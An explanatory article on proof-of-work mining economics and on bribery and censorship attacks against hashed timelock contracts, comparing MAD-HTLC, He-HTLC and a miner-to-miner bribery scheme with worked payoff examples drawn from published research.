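# Collusion and bribery among miners in proof-of-work blockchains

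## What do miners earn, and what do they control?

A blockchain is a public ledger of payments. Thousands of computers hold copies of it and no central office runs it, so the network needs a way to decide who adds to it. In a proof-of-work blockchain, whoever first solves a computational puzzle gets to write the next entry. Miners are the people and companies who run machines to solve the puzzle in return for a reward. Bitcoin, which started in 2009, is the oldest and largest proof-of-work network; Litecoin, Dogecoin, Bitcoin Cash and Monero are others. Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, switched in September 2022 to proof of stake, in which people who lock up coins as collateral do the miners' job.

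Miners choose which payments enter the ledger and, within limits, which version of its most recent history survives. Someone may want to bribe a miner to leave out a payment or abandon a rival's block. The miner should compare the bribe with what mining earns anyway, and the briber has to consider how much one miner can deliver.

### Blocks and hashing

The procedure comes from *Bitcoin*, the 2008 white paper by the pseudonymous Nakamoto. To make a payment, a user signs a transaction with a private key, a secret number that only the owner of the coins should hold. The user then broadcasts the transaction to nodes, the computers that check and relay transactions. Nodes keep it in the mempool, the pool of transactions waiting to be added to the ledger. A miner picks transactions from the mempool, bundles them into a block with a reference to the previous block, and starts hashing.

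A hash function turns any piece of data into what looks like a random number, and the slightest change to the data produces a completely different one. A block is valid only if its hash falls below a target. Nobody can predict the hash, so a miner keeps changing a field that exists for this purpose and hashing the block again until the result is low enough. Others can check that result with a single hash. *Block Chain*, a chapter of Bitcoin's developer guide, gives the example of a target at half the largest possible hash, where every second attempt succeeds on average. The real target is far lower. Figures from BTC Mining Markets' own node, published in *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026), imply about 6 × 10²³ attempts per block.

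Every attempt has the same tiny chance of success, so miner i's chance of finding the next block equals its fraction of the network's computing power, called its hash share, λ_i. A miner with a 2% share finds one block in fifty on average, and its chance of finding the next block stays at 2% however long it has gone without finding one.

### Subsidy and fees

The first transaction in each block, the coinbase transaction, pays the miner the block subsidy, which is newly created coins, and the fees that senders attach to their transactions. The subsidy halves roughly every four years and has been 3.125 bitcoins (BTC) since April 2024. If S is the subsidy and F is the total fees in a block, miner i expects to earn λ_i × (S + F) per block that the network finds, before electricity and hardware costs.

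Fees (F) are small at present. BTC Mining Markets counted 38.69 BTC in fees over the 2,016 blocks that ended on 27 November 2026, equal to 0.61% of the subsidy. That is about 0.019 BTC a block, or some $1,150 at the day's price, compared with a subsidy worth around $187,000. The decline is fairly recent. According to The Block's *2026 Bitcoin Mining Outlook* (2025), miners took in about $17.2 billion in 2025, while the share from fees dropped from about 7% to 1%.

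The sums are smaller still for a single payment. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Rises 7.61% as Weak Fees Pressure Miners* (2026) describes a block that came after a 98-minute gap and contained 3,723 transactions. Its fees totaled 0.1562 BTC, nearly six times the recent average, yet the average payment brought the miner only about $2.50. A miner who leaves out one ordinary transaction therefore gives up a few dollars at most, and less if another payment from the mempool takes its place. This forgone fee (f) is the natural floor for a bribe, though a sender in a hurry can raise it by offering a higher fee.

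### Forks and orphaned blocks

Sometimes two miners find competing blocks within seconds of each other, before the first has reached every node, and the chain forks into two branches. In Nakamoto's design, each node works on the block it received first and keeps the other in case that branch grows longer. The next block usually breaks the tie, because nodes follow the longest chain (strictly, the one that took the most work to build) and those on the shorter branch switch over.

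The losing block is called an orphaned block, though Bitcoin developers more often call it "stale". Other miners can still put its payments into later blocks, but its coinbase transaction is no longer valid, so the miner earns nothing for the electricity spent. The protocol requires miners to wait 100 blocks before spending a coinbase payment, so that nobody spends a reward that a fork then erases.

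A faulty connection can cost a mining pool block rewards. In September 2025, Foundry, one of the largest pools, had 20 blocks orphaned in a short period. *Introducing the merge mining monitor* (2026) attributes this to a probable failure in the pool's system for submitting blocks. Foundry was still finding 30% of the network's blocks, its normal rate, but about half of them never made it into the chain. Otherwise, it would almost certainly have had 15 more blocks in the chain and earned about 46.9 BTC more in subsidy.

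Longer races are rare. In March 2026 the pools AntPool and ViaBTC found two blocks in succession while Foundry found two competing ones. Foundry then found a third, which knocked both of its rivals' blocks out of the chain. In the forum thread *Two block reorg at height 941880* (b10c, 2026), one participant suspected Foundry of deliberately withholding its blocks, a tactic called selfish mining. b10c, a pseudonymous developer who monitors the network, disagreed and has the better evidence. Foundry had briefly mined on top of each rival block before switching to its own, and a test with Bitcoin's standard software reproduced this pattern without any withholding. In the same thread, Anthony Towns estimated that one-block forks occur roughly once per thousand blocks and two-block forks perhaps once every three years. The first figure may be too low, since monitoring nodes often don't receive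 the losing block.

### Difficulty adjustment

Bitcoin aims for a block every ten minutes however many machines are running. After every 2,016 blocks, each node compares the time they took with the two weeks they should have taken, and rescales the puzzle:

new difficulty = old difficulty × (two weeks ÷ actual time)

One adjustment can at most quadruple the difficulty or cut it by three quarters. In November 2026, difficulty fell by 9.13% after 2,016 blocks took 15.4 days, then rose by 7.61% after the next 2,016 took 13.0 days. BTC Mining Markets calculated that a miner who changed nothing could expect 7.08% less subsidy per day after the increase.

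The total subsidy therefore stays near 450 BTC a day however many machines are mining, and over time a miner can win a larger share only if others win less. Bribes and seized deposits appeal to miners partly because they come from outside this fixed total. Difficulty also matters for attacks on rivals' blocks. An orphaned block does not count towards the 2,016 blocks between difficulty adjustments, so if many blocks are orphaned, the count slows, difficulty drops, and the remaining miners spend less to find each block.

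### Leaving a payment out

No rule requires a miner to include any particular transaction. *Block Chain* notes that a block containing only the coinbase transaction is valid. Miners add other transactions to collect the fees. A miner who censors a valid transaction, by deliberately leaving it out, therefore breaks no rule that a node could check.

A miner can censor a payment only for as long as it keeps finding every block, because any other miner who finds one can include the payment and collect the fee. A miner with 30% of the computing power, censoring alone, keeps a payment out of six consecutive blocks with probability 0.3⁶, which is less than one in a thousand, and a longer delay requires other miners' help.

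### Choosing which block to extend

A miner may build on any earlier block, even one the rest of the network is no longer building on, but profiting from this is harder. Nakamoto calculated how many blocks must follow a payment before an attacker mining a secret alternative chain has less than a 0.1% chance of undoing it. Five blocks are enough against an attacker with 10% of the computing power, but it takes 24 against one with 30% and 340 against one with 45%. An attacker with more than half eventually catches up, however many blocks have been added. If two miners combine their computing power, more blocks are needed to protect a payment against them than against either one alone.

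In August 2026, a small group split onto a minority chain in support of BIP-110, a proposal to restrict non-financial data on Bitcoin for a year (The Block, *Bitcoin’s BIP-110 supporters split onto minority chain as main network pulls ahead*, 2026). From block 961,632 on, supporters' nodes rejected any block that did not signal support. *BIP-110 monitoring stream* (b10c, 2026) recorded an ordinary block at that height at 19:36 UTC and a competing block that signalled support at 20:12. The supporters found their second block at 21:49, when the main chain had already reached block 961,638. Three days later they had not found a third, and the main chain was more than 400 blocks ahead.

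The Bitcoin engineer Jameson Lopp had predicted that rational miners would not stay long on such a branch, because they could not collect their rewards. A miner can choose any branch, but gets paid only if enough other miners choose it too. With 1% of the earlier computing power, a branch gets 1.44 blocks a day, so a miner there waits about ten weeks for the 100 blocks that unlock a coinbase payment. The difficulty drops only after 2,016 blocks. Lopp estimated that wait at nearly three years, though at exactly 1% it is closer to four.

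### Taking tokens that a contract leaves open

Miners cannot take other people's coins. Spending coins requires meeting a condition, usually a signature made with the owner's private key, and controlling the blocks does not reveal that key. If a miner included a payment with a forged signature, every other node would reject the block as invalid, and the miner would lose the reward. Nakamoto wrote that even an attacker with most of the computing power can only try to take back money that the attacker recently spent.

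Some contracts let anyone who knows certain secrets spend the funds, without a particular person's signature. Certain variants of the hashed timelock contract (HTLC), which pays a recipient for revealing a secret before a deadline and otherwise refunds the payer, include such a spending condition. Once the secrets are public, anyone can write a valid claim, but the miner of a block has an advantage because it decides which claim to include and can choose its own. Miners can confiscate funds this way only if the contract's designers included such a condition. If every spending condition requires the owner's signature, miners can delay a payment but cannot take it.

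### Who decides inside a mining pool

Most miners belong to a mining pool and do not assemble their own blocks. The pool combines its members' computing power and splits the rewards, so each member receives small, frequent payments instead of rare, large ones. To work out whom to pay, according to *Mining*, another chapter of the developer guide, the operator sets members a puzzle much easier than the network's. Each solution a member sends in, called a "share", proves that the member has done some work. If the pool's puzzle is 100 times easier, about one share in 100 will also solve the network's puzzle, so the operator can pay a hundredth of a block's payout for each share.

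The operator also builds the block. Under Stratum, the protocol that most pools have long used, members receive the coinbase transaction and a few hashes representing the block's other transactions. They cannot inspect those transactions or add their own. A member could therefore help censor a payment without being able to tell until the block is public, and perhaps not even then. Members can leave a pool whose conduct they dislike, but only once they notice that conduct.

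This leaves a briber with fewer people to persuade, perhaps even fewer than the number of named pools suggests. Several small pools send out block templates very similar to AntPool's, and b10c's *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025* reports that they are commonly assumed to relay AntPool's work under their own names. Which pools belong to the group is still guesswork.

A newer version of the protocol, Stratum V2, can let pool members choose the transactions. Foundry and AntPool joined its working group in May 2026, according to crypto.news' *Foundry and AntPool back Stratum V2 protocol*. The large pools would have the same computing power under V2, but their operators might no longer control what goes into the blocks.

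### Dominant strategies, equilibria and side payments

b10c's defence of Foundry rests on a small piece of game theory. Take a pool with 1% of the computing power that has just found a block, while the other 99% has moved to a competitor's. If the pool gives up its block and follows the others, it has a 1% chance of earning the next reward. If it stays on its own block it has the same 1% chance of finding the next one, and success now brings two rewards. Staying is better, b10c concludes, "no matter the odds".

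Staying is nearly a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the others do. It falls short because it depends on the others moving to the longer branch once the pool has extended it. If they had agreed to ignore the pool's blocks, staying would earn nothing.

In a simple example of censorship, miners A and B have equal hash shares, and a payment with a fee worth 2 is waiting in the mempool. If both leave it out until a deadline passes, A can seize a deposit worth 10. If both are willing to include it, each has an even chance of getting the fee, worth 1 on average. If only one is willing, that miner gets the fee before the deadline. The block subsidy is the same in every case, so it can be ignored.

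| | B includes the payment | B censors it |
|---|---|---|
| A includes the payment | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 0 |
| A censors it | A gets 0, B gets 2 | A gets 10, B gets 0 |

B earns more by including the payment, whether A includes it (1 against 0) or censors it (2 against 0), so including is B's dominant strategy. A has no dominant strategy, because its best choice depends on B's. But A can predict that B will include the payment, and A then earns 1 by including it and 0 by censoring it, so both miners include it. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium because neither miner can gain by changing only its own choice. Together they earn 2, although 10 was available.

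A side payment, money that passes between miners outside the protocol's own rewards, can change this. Suppose A promises to pay B 3 for censoring, regardless of what A then does. B now gets 3 by censoring and at most 2 by including, so censoring becomes B's dominant strategy. A also censors, seizes the deposit and keeps 7.

If A promises to pay the 3 only if the deposit comes in, the bribe is safer for A but less reliable. It is an equilibrium for both to censor the payment, which gives A 7 and B 3. It is also an equilibrium for both to include it, because if B expects A to include the payment, B earns 1 by including it too and nothing by censoring it. The bribe now works only if B believes that A will censor the payment.

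## Why do some payment contracts let miners seize tokens?

A plain HTLC gives the payer a reason to bribe miners. Researchers have tried to counter this by letting any miner take the money if the payer cheats, so that miners gain more than they would from the bribe. But this reward turned out to give miners a reason to collude.

Suppose Alice has coins on one blockchain, Bob has tokens on another, and they want to swap without trusting each other. Alice picks a secret, called the preimage, and gives Bob only its hash. Each then locks funds in a hashed timelock contract (HTLC) that pays the other if they present the preimage. When Alice claims Bob's tokens, her transaction makes the preimage public, and Bob uses it to claim her coins. If she never claims them, Bob gets his tokens back after a deadline. Payment channels, which let two people lock up funds once and then pay each other without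 recording each payment on the blockchain, rely on similar contracts to settle disputes.

Suppose Bob's payment (P) is 1,000 tokens. Alice's fee is 1 token more than a miner could earn by filling the space with another transaction, so the forgone fee (f) is 1 token. She broadcasts her claim when four more blocks must pass before Bob can take a refund, so the censorship window (n) is four blocks.

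### Bob pays miners to ignore Alice

Bob can read the preimage in the mempool as soon as Alice broadcasts her claim. He can then collect her coins, and if miners leave her claim out for four blocks, he also gets his own 1,000 tokens back. Winzer, Herd and Faust (2019), in *Temporary Censorship Attacks in the Presence of Rational Miners*, proposed that Bob pay miners to do this through a second contract, which monitors the chain and rewards them for each block without Alice's claim. This works on Ethereum, but Bitcoin's scripting language is too limited for it.

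Say the bribe (b) is 2 tokens per block. Awathare (2025), in *Decentralized Exchange that Mitigate a Bribery Attack*, gives a formula for what Bob has left:

profit = P − (n + 1) × b − Bob's fees

The extra bribe goes to the miner whose block triggers the payout. Bob also pays one fee for his refund and one for setting up the bribe contract. If each fee is 1 token, he keeps 1,000 − 10 − 2 = 988 tokens. If he had been honest, all 1,000 would have gone to Alice.

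If Bob pays for each censored block whatever happens afterwards, a miner gets 2 tokens instead of 1 and should accept. If he pays only if the censorship succeeds, there are again two equilibria: all miners cooperate, or none do. A miner who expects everyone else to include Alice's claim can collect this conditional bribe only by finding every remaining block itself. *MAD-HTLC* (Tsabary, Yechieli and colleagues, 2020) reports Winzer and colleagues' finding that the cost to Bob of making cooperation a dominant strategy grows exponentially with the length of the window.

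Tsabary and colleagues found a simpler bribe that also works on Bitcoin: Bob attaches a large fee to his own refund. Miners can reason backwards from the deadline. Whoever finds the first block in which the refund is valid collects Bob's fee. One block earlier, a miner can take Alice's extra token now or keep a chance λ_i of winning Bob's fee. The choice is the same at every earlier block, because if everyone waits, each miner's chance of finding the decisive block is still λ_i. Even the smallest miner, with hash share λ_min, prefers to wait if

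Bob's fee > ordinary fee + f ÷ λ_min

If the smallest miner has 1% of the mining power, Bob has to offer just over 100 tokens above the ordinary fee, and he keeps about 900. Paying a bribe in each block is much cheaper than this single fee for a four-block window. Over 144 blocks, about a day on Bitcoin, the per-block bribes would cost 292 tokens including fees, while the single fee would still be about 100. Tsabary and colleagues identified one real payment channel where a $2 bribe could have brought in $25,000. In *Timelocked Bribing* (Khabbazian, Nadahalli and Wattenhofer, 2020), the cheating party leaves miners even more, almost the whole payment.

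*Bribe & Fork* (Avarikioti, Kedzior and colleagues, 2024) points out that if the smallest miner has 0.01% of the mining power, the bribe needed on Bitcoin rises to about 1 BTC, more than ten times what a typical Lightning channel holds. In the example, it would be 10,000 tokens, ten times the payment. The paper proposes bribing only the largest miner, which threatens to orphan any block containing Alice's claim and locks up collateral that it loses if the claim gets through. If that miner has 20% of the mining power and fees average 1 token, the paper's formula gives a bribe of roughly 20 tokens. The paper puts the cost on Bitcoin as low as $125, though the miner also has to tie up around $30,000 temporarily.

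Bob probably doesn't need every miner to agree. A miner with 0.01% of the hash power has about a 1 in 2,500 chance of finding any of the four blocks, so Bob could ignore that miner.

The software is a more practical obstacle. Bitcoin Core, which about 97% of Bitcoin nodes ran in 2020, did not keep transactions whose timelock had not expired. A miner using it would never see Bob's offer and would include Alice's claim for its fee. Tsabary and colleagues changed this with about 150 lines of code.

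### MAD-HTLC makes miners the enforcers

The MAD-HTLC contract adds a second secret that only Bob knows and requires him to deposit collateral (V), here 400 tokens. Alice can take the payment with her secret, Bob can take it with his after the deadline, and anyone who knows both secrets can take it at any time. The collateral stays locked until the deadline. After that, Bob can withdraw it with just his signature, or anyone can take it with both secrets.

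Suppose Bob tries the same bribe again. Alice's secret is already public, and Bob must publish his own to claim his refund. A miner who sees both secrets can take all 1,400 tokens, so it has no reason to put Bob's refund in a block for a small fee. Bob loses his collateral and any bribes he has already paid. Alice gets nothing either, which is why the name includes MAD, short for "mutual assured destruction".

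The collateral deters Bob from acting out of spite. Without it, once Alice had claimed, Bob would get nothing whatever he did, so he could publish his secret just to spoil her payment. With 400 tokens at risk, he is better off keeping quiet.

Enforcement requires very few participants. Miners running ordinary software include Alice's claim immediately. Only miners sophisticated enough to wait for Bob's fee, but not to notice that they could seize a larger amount themselves, would help him, and a single alert miner or user can spoil the plan.

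Tsabary and colleagues tested whether anyone would notice a chance to take a deposit on Ethereum, which still used proof of work at the time. They broadcast transactions that revealed both secrets, with fees too low for miners to include them, and nobody took the deposit. When they then tried to take it themselves through the third route, someone else, probably a bot that copies profitable transactions, outbid them and got it. So at least one party was watching for profitable transactions to copy, but nobody had combined the two secrets unprompted.

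### Reverse bribery

Wadhwa, Stöter and colleagues (2023), in *He-HTLC*, noticed that Bob and a miner can share the prize. If everyone is honest, Alice gets the payment, Bob gets his collateral back and miners get only fees. If Bob gives his secret to a miner after Alice has revealed hers, the miner can take the 1,000-token payment and pay Bob for his help. They call this reverse bribery because the miner now bribes the payer. Both come out ahead if

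V − Bob's fee < bribe < P − Alice's fee

With fees of 1 token, any bribe between 399 and 999 tokens leaves both the miner and Bob better off. If the miner pays Bob 500, it keeps 500 instead of Alice's 1-token fee, and Bob gets 500 instead of the 399 he would have had from his collateral. The collateral goes to whichever miner finds the block at the deadline, since by then everyone knows both secrets.

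This doesn't contradict Tsabary and colleagues' proof that MAD-HTLC is safe, because the proof assumes that miners pick the most profitable transactions from the mempool. Wadhwa and colleagues call such miners "passively rational", while "actively rational" miners also look for deals outside the mempool.

But who moves first? If Bob hands over the secret, the miner has no reason to pay, and if the miner pays, Bob has no reason to hand it over. Wadhwa and colleagues solve this using the fact that a miner can work on a block knowing only the hash of a transaction in it:

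1. Bob writes the transaction that gives the payment to the miner. He sends the miner its hash, along with a proof, from secure hardware or cryptography, that the hidden transaction is correct.
2. The miner puts the hash in its block, adds a payment to Bob in the coinbase transaction, and starts mining.
3. If it finds a valid block, it sends the block to Bob. He checks his payment, fills in the missing transaction and broadcasts the result.

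Bob cannot take the bribe without giving the miner the 1,000 tokens, because both payments are in the same block. After Bob broadcasts the block, the miner could try to replace it with a version that leaves out the bribe, but would risk losing the block reward. The scheme therefore assumes that the bribe is smaller than the block reward, which included a subsidy of 6.25 BTC at the time.

A larger collateral makes Bob harder to bribe. According to the He-HTLC researchers' 2022 post on the research blog Decentralized Thoughts, the attack is profitable only if P > (1 − λ_i) × V, where P is the payment, V is Bob's collateral and λ_i is the miner's share of mining power. Bob would have to put up 1,250 tokens to secure a payment of 1,000 against a miner with a 20% share.

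Even that fails against a hybrid attack. Bob first promises miners bribes to censor Alice until the deadline. One miner can then take both the payment and the collateral in the same block and use them to return Bob's collateral, pay the promised bribes and give Bob something extra. In the example, delaying Alice's claim costs about 9 tokens if miners with half the computing power are willing to deal.

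Alice can defend herself by claiming early and paying a higher fee. Wadhwa and colleagues estimate that she needs a fee of about 0.01 BTC to protect a 2 BTC payment claimed a day before the deadline. They stress that this is about 4,550 times the normal cost of closing a channel, but it is only 0.5% of the payment. With a four-block window, the same formula gives a fee of 111 tokens on a payment of 1,000, so most of the protection comes from claiming early.

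Awathare notes that a miner can also collude with Alice. She would hold back her claim until the deadline, wait for Bob to publish his secret to get his refund, and then give her own secret to a miner. The miner would take 1,400 tokens, pay her perhaps 1,050 and keep 350. Bob would lose everything even though he followed the rules. The plan is risky for Alice because a miner outside the deal might process Bob's refund first.

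### The block-broadcasting attack

In Wadhwa and colleagues' version, the miner can keep most of the gain by paying Bob little more than his collateral. Awathare argues that Bob can reverse this split because he decides whether to broadcast the finished block.

Bob bribes miners to censor Alice until the deadline, as in the plain HTLC. After the deadline, he completes a block only if its coinbase transaction pays him 998 of the 1,000 tokens and the block returns his collateral. After bribes and fees, he keeps 986 tokens on top of the collateral, 2 fewer than in the plain HTLC. In a variant, the miner takes the collateral as well and passes nearly all of it on to Bob, who ends up with 985.

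The 998 tokens are within the range that Wadhwa and colleagues had already worked out, so the attack exploits the same weakness as before. The new claim is that Bob gets nearly all of the gain. This seems plausible if many miners are willing to deal, because a miner whose block Bob refuses to complete loses the whole block reward and so has good reason to meet his terms. If only one miner were willing, Bob would be less able to hold out for more than 500 tokens, especially since he has to keep paying for censorship while he waits.

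### He-HTLC burns the payment

He-HTLC, the replacement that Wadhwa and colleagues designed, makes the prize smaller and slows down Bob's refund. Bob again locks up 1,000 tokens for Alice and 400 as collateral, this time in one contract. A second contract is used only if he asks for a refund.

| Route | Who can use it, and when | Where the tokens go | Why it exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's claim | Alice, with her secret | 1,000 to Alice, 400 to Bob | Completes the payment and returns the collateral without Bob's secret |
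| Bob's refund request | Bob, with his secret, after the deadline | 1,400 to the second contract | Lets Bob recover his tokens if Alice never claims, but makes him show his secret first |
| Bob's refund | Bob, a set number of blocks (ℓ) after his request | 1,400 to Bob | Gives miners time to catch a dishonest request |
| Miner's seizure | Any miner, once both secrets are public and Bob has made his request | 400 to the miner, 1,000 destroyed | Punishes Bob without leaving a miner enough to buy his help |

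Burning the payment removes the motive for reverse bribery. The most a miner can seize is 400 tokens, which Bob would get back anyway by being honest, so the miner cannot offer him more and still profit. Alice has no reason to collude either, as long as the collateral is no larger than the payment. In this example, she gets 999 tokens by claiming on time and could get at most 400 by colluding.

The wait makes ordinary bribery unprofitable. After Bob makes his request, any miner who finds a block can seize the 400 tokens, so he has to pay each of them about that much not to. Bribing three miners would cost about 1,200 tokens, which is more than the payment he is trying to recover, and bribing four would cost more than the 1,400 tokens in the contract. Wadhwa and colleagues require V ≥ P ÷ (κ − 1) + f, where V is the collateral, P is the payment, κ is the number of different miners expected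 to find a block during the wait, and f is the ordinary fee. With 400 tokens of collateral and a fee of 1, κ has to be at least 4.

How long that takes depends on how concentrated mining is. With five miners of equal size, eight blocks come from just over four different miners on average, so Bob would wait about 80 minutes on Bitcoin. He can also put up less collateral and wait longer. With 100 tokens, he would need 12 different miners. But miners who act together count as one, so if the pools around AntPool are one operation, Bob has fewer separate miners to bribe than the calculation assumes.

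Bitcoin scripts can restrict who spends tokens but not where the tokens go, so Alice and Bob have to sign every permitted transaction in advance, including the one that lets a miner seize the collateral. Alice then puts that transaction on the chain for any miner to find. A miner who uses it receives the 400 tokens as a transaction fee.

### When does an honest Bob reveal his secret?

In both designs, Bob's safety depends on keeping his secret if Alice has revealed hers. In Tsabary and colleagues' protocol, if the MAD-HTLC enters the chain in block j with a timeout of T blocks, Bob waits until block j + T − 1 exists, when his refund could go into the next block. He then checks whether Alice has published her claim. If she hasn't, he reveals his secret to claim the payment and the collateral. If she has, he withdraws only the collateral, for which his signature is enough.

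Alice's claim counts as "published" once she broadcasts it to the mempool, so an honest Bob doesn't reveal his secret even when miners are keeping her claim out of blocks.

Under He-HTLC, too, Bob should add his secret to a refund request only if Alice has not revealed hers by the deadline. The proof that the contract is safe relies on his staying silent otherwise. Waiting can be harder for Bob than under MAD-HTLC, because he gets his collateral back only through Alice's claim or by revealing his secret. If miners keep ignoring her claim, his 400 tokens stay locked. He should still wait, since her claim remains valid after the deadline and revealing his secret would let a miner take the collateral.

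To follow the rule, Bob has to know what Alice has broadcast. Both papers model a single mempool that everyone sees at once, but in reality each node keeps its own. If Bob's node misses Alice's claim, he may reveal his secret in good faith and lose his collateral.

Awathare instead assumes that an honest Bob in He-HTLC reveals his secret whenever Alice's has not appeared on the chain, even if hers is already in the mempool. A scheme in which miners bribe one another to seize the collateral depends on this assumption.

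## How can one miner pay others to censor a payment and seize the deposit?

He-HTLC lets miners seize Bob's collateral to stop him from cheating, but Awathare argues that they can do so even when Alice and Bob both follow the rules. The miners leave Alice's claim out of their blocks until the deadline passes. Bob finds no claim on the chain, asks for his refund and publishes his secret, and a miner takes the deposit.

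Awathare calls this the miner-to-miner bribery attack because the miner who ends up with the deposit pays the others to keep the claim out of their blocks. Alice and Bob both lose, and neither takes part in the bribery, unlike in the earlier schemes, where Bob paid miners or a miner paid Bob or Alice.

### From locked deposits to the payout

The example can stay as it was, with a payment (P) of 1,000 tokens, a deposit at stake (V) of 400, a forgone fee (f) of 1, a censorship window (n) of four blocks and a bribe (b) of 2 tokens per censored block. The attack has five steps:

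1. One miner sets up a smart contract, and every miner who wants to take part locks 400 tokens in it, the same amount as Bob's collateral. They do this before Alice broadcasts her claim or immediately afterwards.
2. Alice's claim reaches the mempool, so the miners now know her secret. Whoever finds a block leaves the claim out and registers the block with the bribery contract, which will pay 2 tokens for it if the plan succeeds.
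3. The deadline passes. Bob sends his refund request, which contains his secret.
4. The miner who finds the next block puts in Bob's request and, right behind it, the transaction that seizes the collateral. That miner gets 400 tokens, and Alice's 1,000 are destroyed.
5. Anyone can now present Alice's secret to the bribery contract and trigger the payout. The bribes come out of the deposit that the seizing miner locked in step 1, along with 2 tokens for whoever triggered the payout. All the other deposits go back to their owners.

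If Alice's claim gets into a block before the deadline, the miners recover their deposits and nobody receives a bribe.

Miners have to lock deposits in advance because one who has just seized 400 tokens has no reason to pay the others. In this example, 10 tokens each would be enough to cover four bribes and the payment for triggering the payout. At 400 each, three miners tie up 1,200 tokens to win 400, and fifty would tie up 20,000. They get nearly all of it back, so the main cost is that the money sits idle for a while.

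In step 4 the miner should seize the collateral at once, because both secrets are public and the next miner to find a block could take it instead. A miner with a quarter of the computing power would have a one-in-four chance of still getting the money after waiting one block, and a one-in-sixteen chance after waiting two. Awathare's model also rules out forks, so nobody tries to orphan the block in which a rival seized the deposit.

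Like Bob's bribery contract, this one cannot run on Bitcoin, and Ethereum no longer has miners. Wadhwa and colleagues point out, about their own attack, that the bribery contract and the HTLC can be on different blockchains if a bridge passes information between them and the miners work on both. That would make the attack possible on more networks but harder to organise. The argument that the attack works is based on the contract's rules and on proofs, not on experiments. Awathare's experiments measure the cost and speed of a proposed replacement for He-HTLC.

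### Payoffs in a four-block window

Suppose three miners share all the computing power. Miner 1 finds two of the four blocks in the window, and miners 2 and 3 find one each. Miner 3 also finds the first block after the deadline. The table applies Awathare's comparison to this example and leaves out block subsidies and ordinary fees.

| | Alice claims on time | Alice never claims and Bob takes his refund | The miners carry out the attack |
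|---|---|---|---|
| Miner 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Miner 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Miner 3 | 0 | 1 | 393 |
| Alice | 999 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob | 400 | 1,399 | 0 |
| Destroyed | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

If everyone is honest and Alice claims the deposit, miner 1, who finds the first block, earns her fee. In the attack, miner 3 seizes 400 tokens. It pays 6 tokens in bribes, two bribes to miner 1 and one to miner 2, and a fee of 1 token for using the bribery contract, which leaves it with 393. It also owes itself a bribe for its own block, but this doesn't change its total. If somebody else triggers the payout, miner 3 ends up with 2 fewer tokens.

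The miners together gain about 400 tokens by blocking a payment of 1,000 that none of them receives. In a swap between two blockchains, Alice bears most of the loss, because she gives up her coins and gets nothing for them. Bob has seen her secret, so he can still collect the coins she locked on the other chain. Compared with an honest swap, he loses only his 400 tokens of collateral.

Awathare also describes a second way to divide the deposit, in proportion to the number of blocks each miner censored. Miner 1 would then get 200 tokens and the other two 100 each, before the contract fee. Awathare says the formal analysis uses this division, but the formulas contain the bribe b and a separate prize for the seizing miner, so they describe the first arrangement.

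### Accepting a bribe, offering one and acting alone

Awathare gives three conditions under which a miner should leave out Alice's claim. The conditions distinguish active miners, who join the bribery contract, from passive miners, who lock no funds and make no promises but may still wait for a chance to seize the deposit. The paper calls censorship a dominant strategy under all three conditions, although each calculation assumes that the other miners censor too.

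An active miner should accept bribes if

n × b × λ_i ÷ λ_C > f

Here λ_C is the combined hash share of the miners in the coalition, so miner i finds a fraction λ_i ÷ λ_C of the coalition's blocks on average. The bribes total n × b, or 8 tokens. If everyone has joined, a miner with 25% of the computing power can expect 2 tokens, which is more than the 1-token fee. A miner with 1% can expect only 0.08 tokens and should refuse.

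The bribe would have to exceed 25 tokens a block, or 100 for the whole window, to persuade the 1% miner on these terms. Tsabary and colleagues found the same 100-token threshold for Bob's single large fee in a plain HTLC, because the smallest miner there also compares Alice's full fee with a small share of a larger sum.

This comparison overstates the per-block bribe needed. A miner chooses a block's contents before it knows whether it will find the block, but the choice matters only if it does. The miner then has either Alice's 1-token fee or a registered bribe of 2 tokens. A 2-token bribe is therefore enough for a miner of any size if the attack is sure to succeed, but the bribe has to be larger if the attack may fail.

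An active miner should offer bribes, according to Awathare, if

V × λ_i ÷ λ_C + n × b × (2 × λ_i ÷ λ_C − 1) > f

The first term is the miner's expected prize, which is the deposit multiplied by the miner's chance of seizing it. The second is the bribes the miner receives for its own blocks, n × b × λ_i ÷ λ_C, minus those it pays for everyone else's, n × b × (1 − λ_i ÷ λ_C). For a miner with 25%, the total is 100 + 2 − 6 = 96 tokens, far more than the fee.

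The condition for acting alone is much simpler. A passive miner should censor if

λ_i × V > f

A miner with 25% of the computing power has an expected prize of 100 tokens. Waiting is profitable for any miner with at least f ÷ V of the computing power, here 0.25%. If the other miners include Alice's claim whenever they can, a miner censoring alone, meaning without an agreement, wins the deposit only if it finds every block in the window and the next one too.

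The reasoning is the same as for the bribe Tsabary and colleagues describe, with Bob's collateral replacing the fee he would have offered. Bob locks up the collateral to show that he will not bribe anyone, but it gives miners the same reason to wait as a bribe would.

A smaller deposit, which He-HTLC allows in return for a longer wait, weakens that reason. With a deposit of 100 tokens, only miners with more than 1% of the computing power would gain by waiting. Alice can also raise her fee, but to outbid the expected prize of a miner with 30%, she would have to give up more than 120 tokens if the deposit is 400, or more than 30 if it is 100.

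### The bribes cancel out

Suppose that every miner has joined and all of them censor. Miner i finds the first block after the deadline with probability λ_i. If it does, it seizes the deposit and pays the others for their blocks, which leaves V − n × b × (1 − λ_i) on average. If another miner finds that block, miner i receives n × b × λ_i on average for its own blocks. Its expected income from the contract is therefore

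λ_i × [V − n × b × (1 − λ_i)] + (1 − λ_i) × n × b × λ_i = λ_i × V

On average, each member pays as much in bribes as it receives, whatever the size of the bribe. For example, a member with 10% of the computing power earns 10% of the bribes and has a 10% chance of having to pay all of them.

The next table compares this calculation with Awathare's condition for offering a bribe, again with a deposit of 400 and bribes of 2 tokens.

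| Hash share | Average income if it seizes the deposit | Average income if another miner does | Expected income | Income according to Awathare's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 396 | 4 | 200 | 200 |
| 25% | 394 | 2 | 100 | 96 |
| 1% | 392.08 | 0.08 | 4 | −3.84 |

The formula multiplies the deposit by the miner's chance of winning it but subtracts the bribes to other miners in full, as if the miner had to pay them even when someone else seized the deposit. Under the contract's rules, only the miner who seizes the deposit pays. A miner could promise to pay everyone regardless, but then the bribes to itself would not be income either, and the figure for the 25% miner would be 94.

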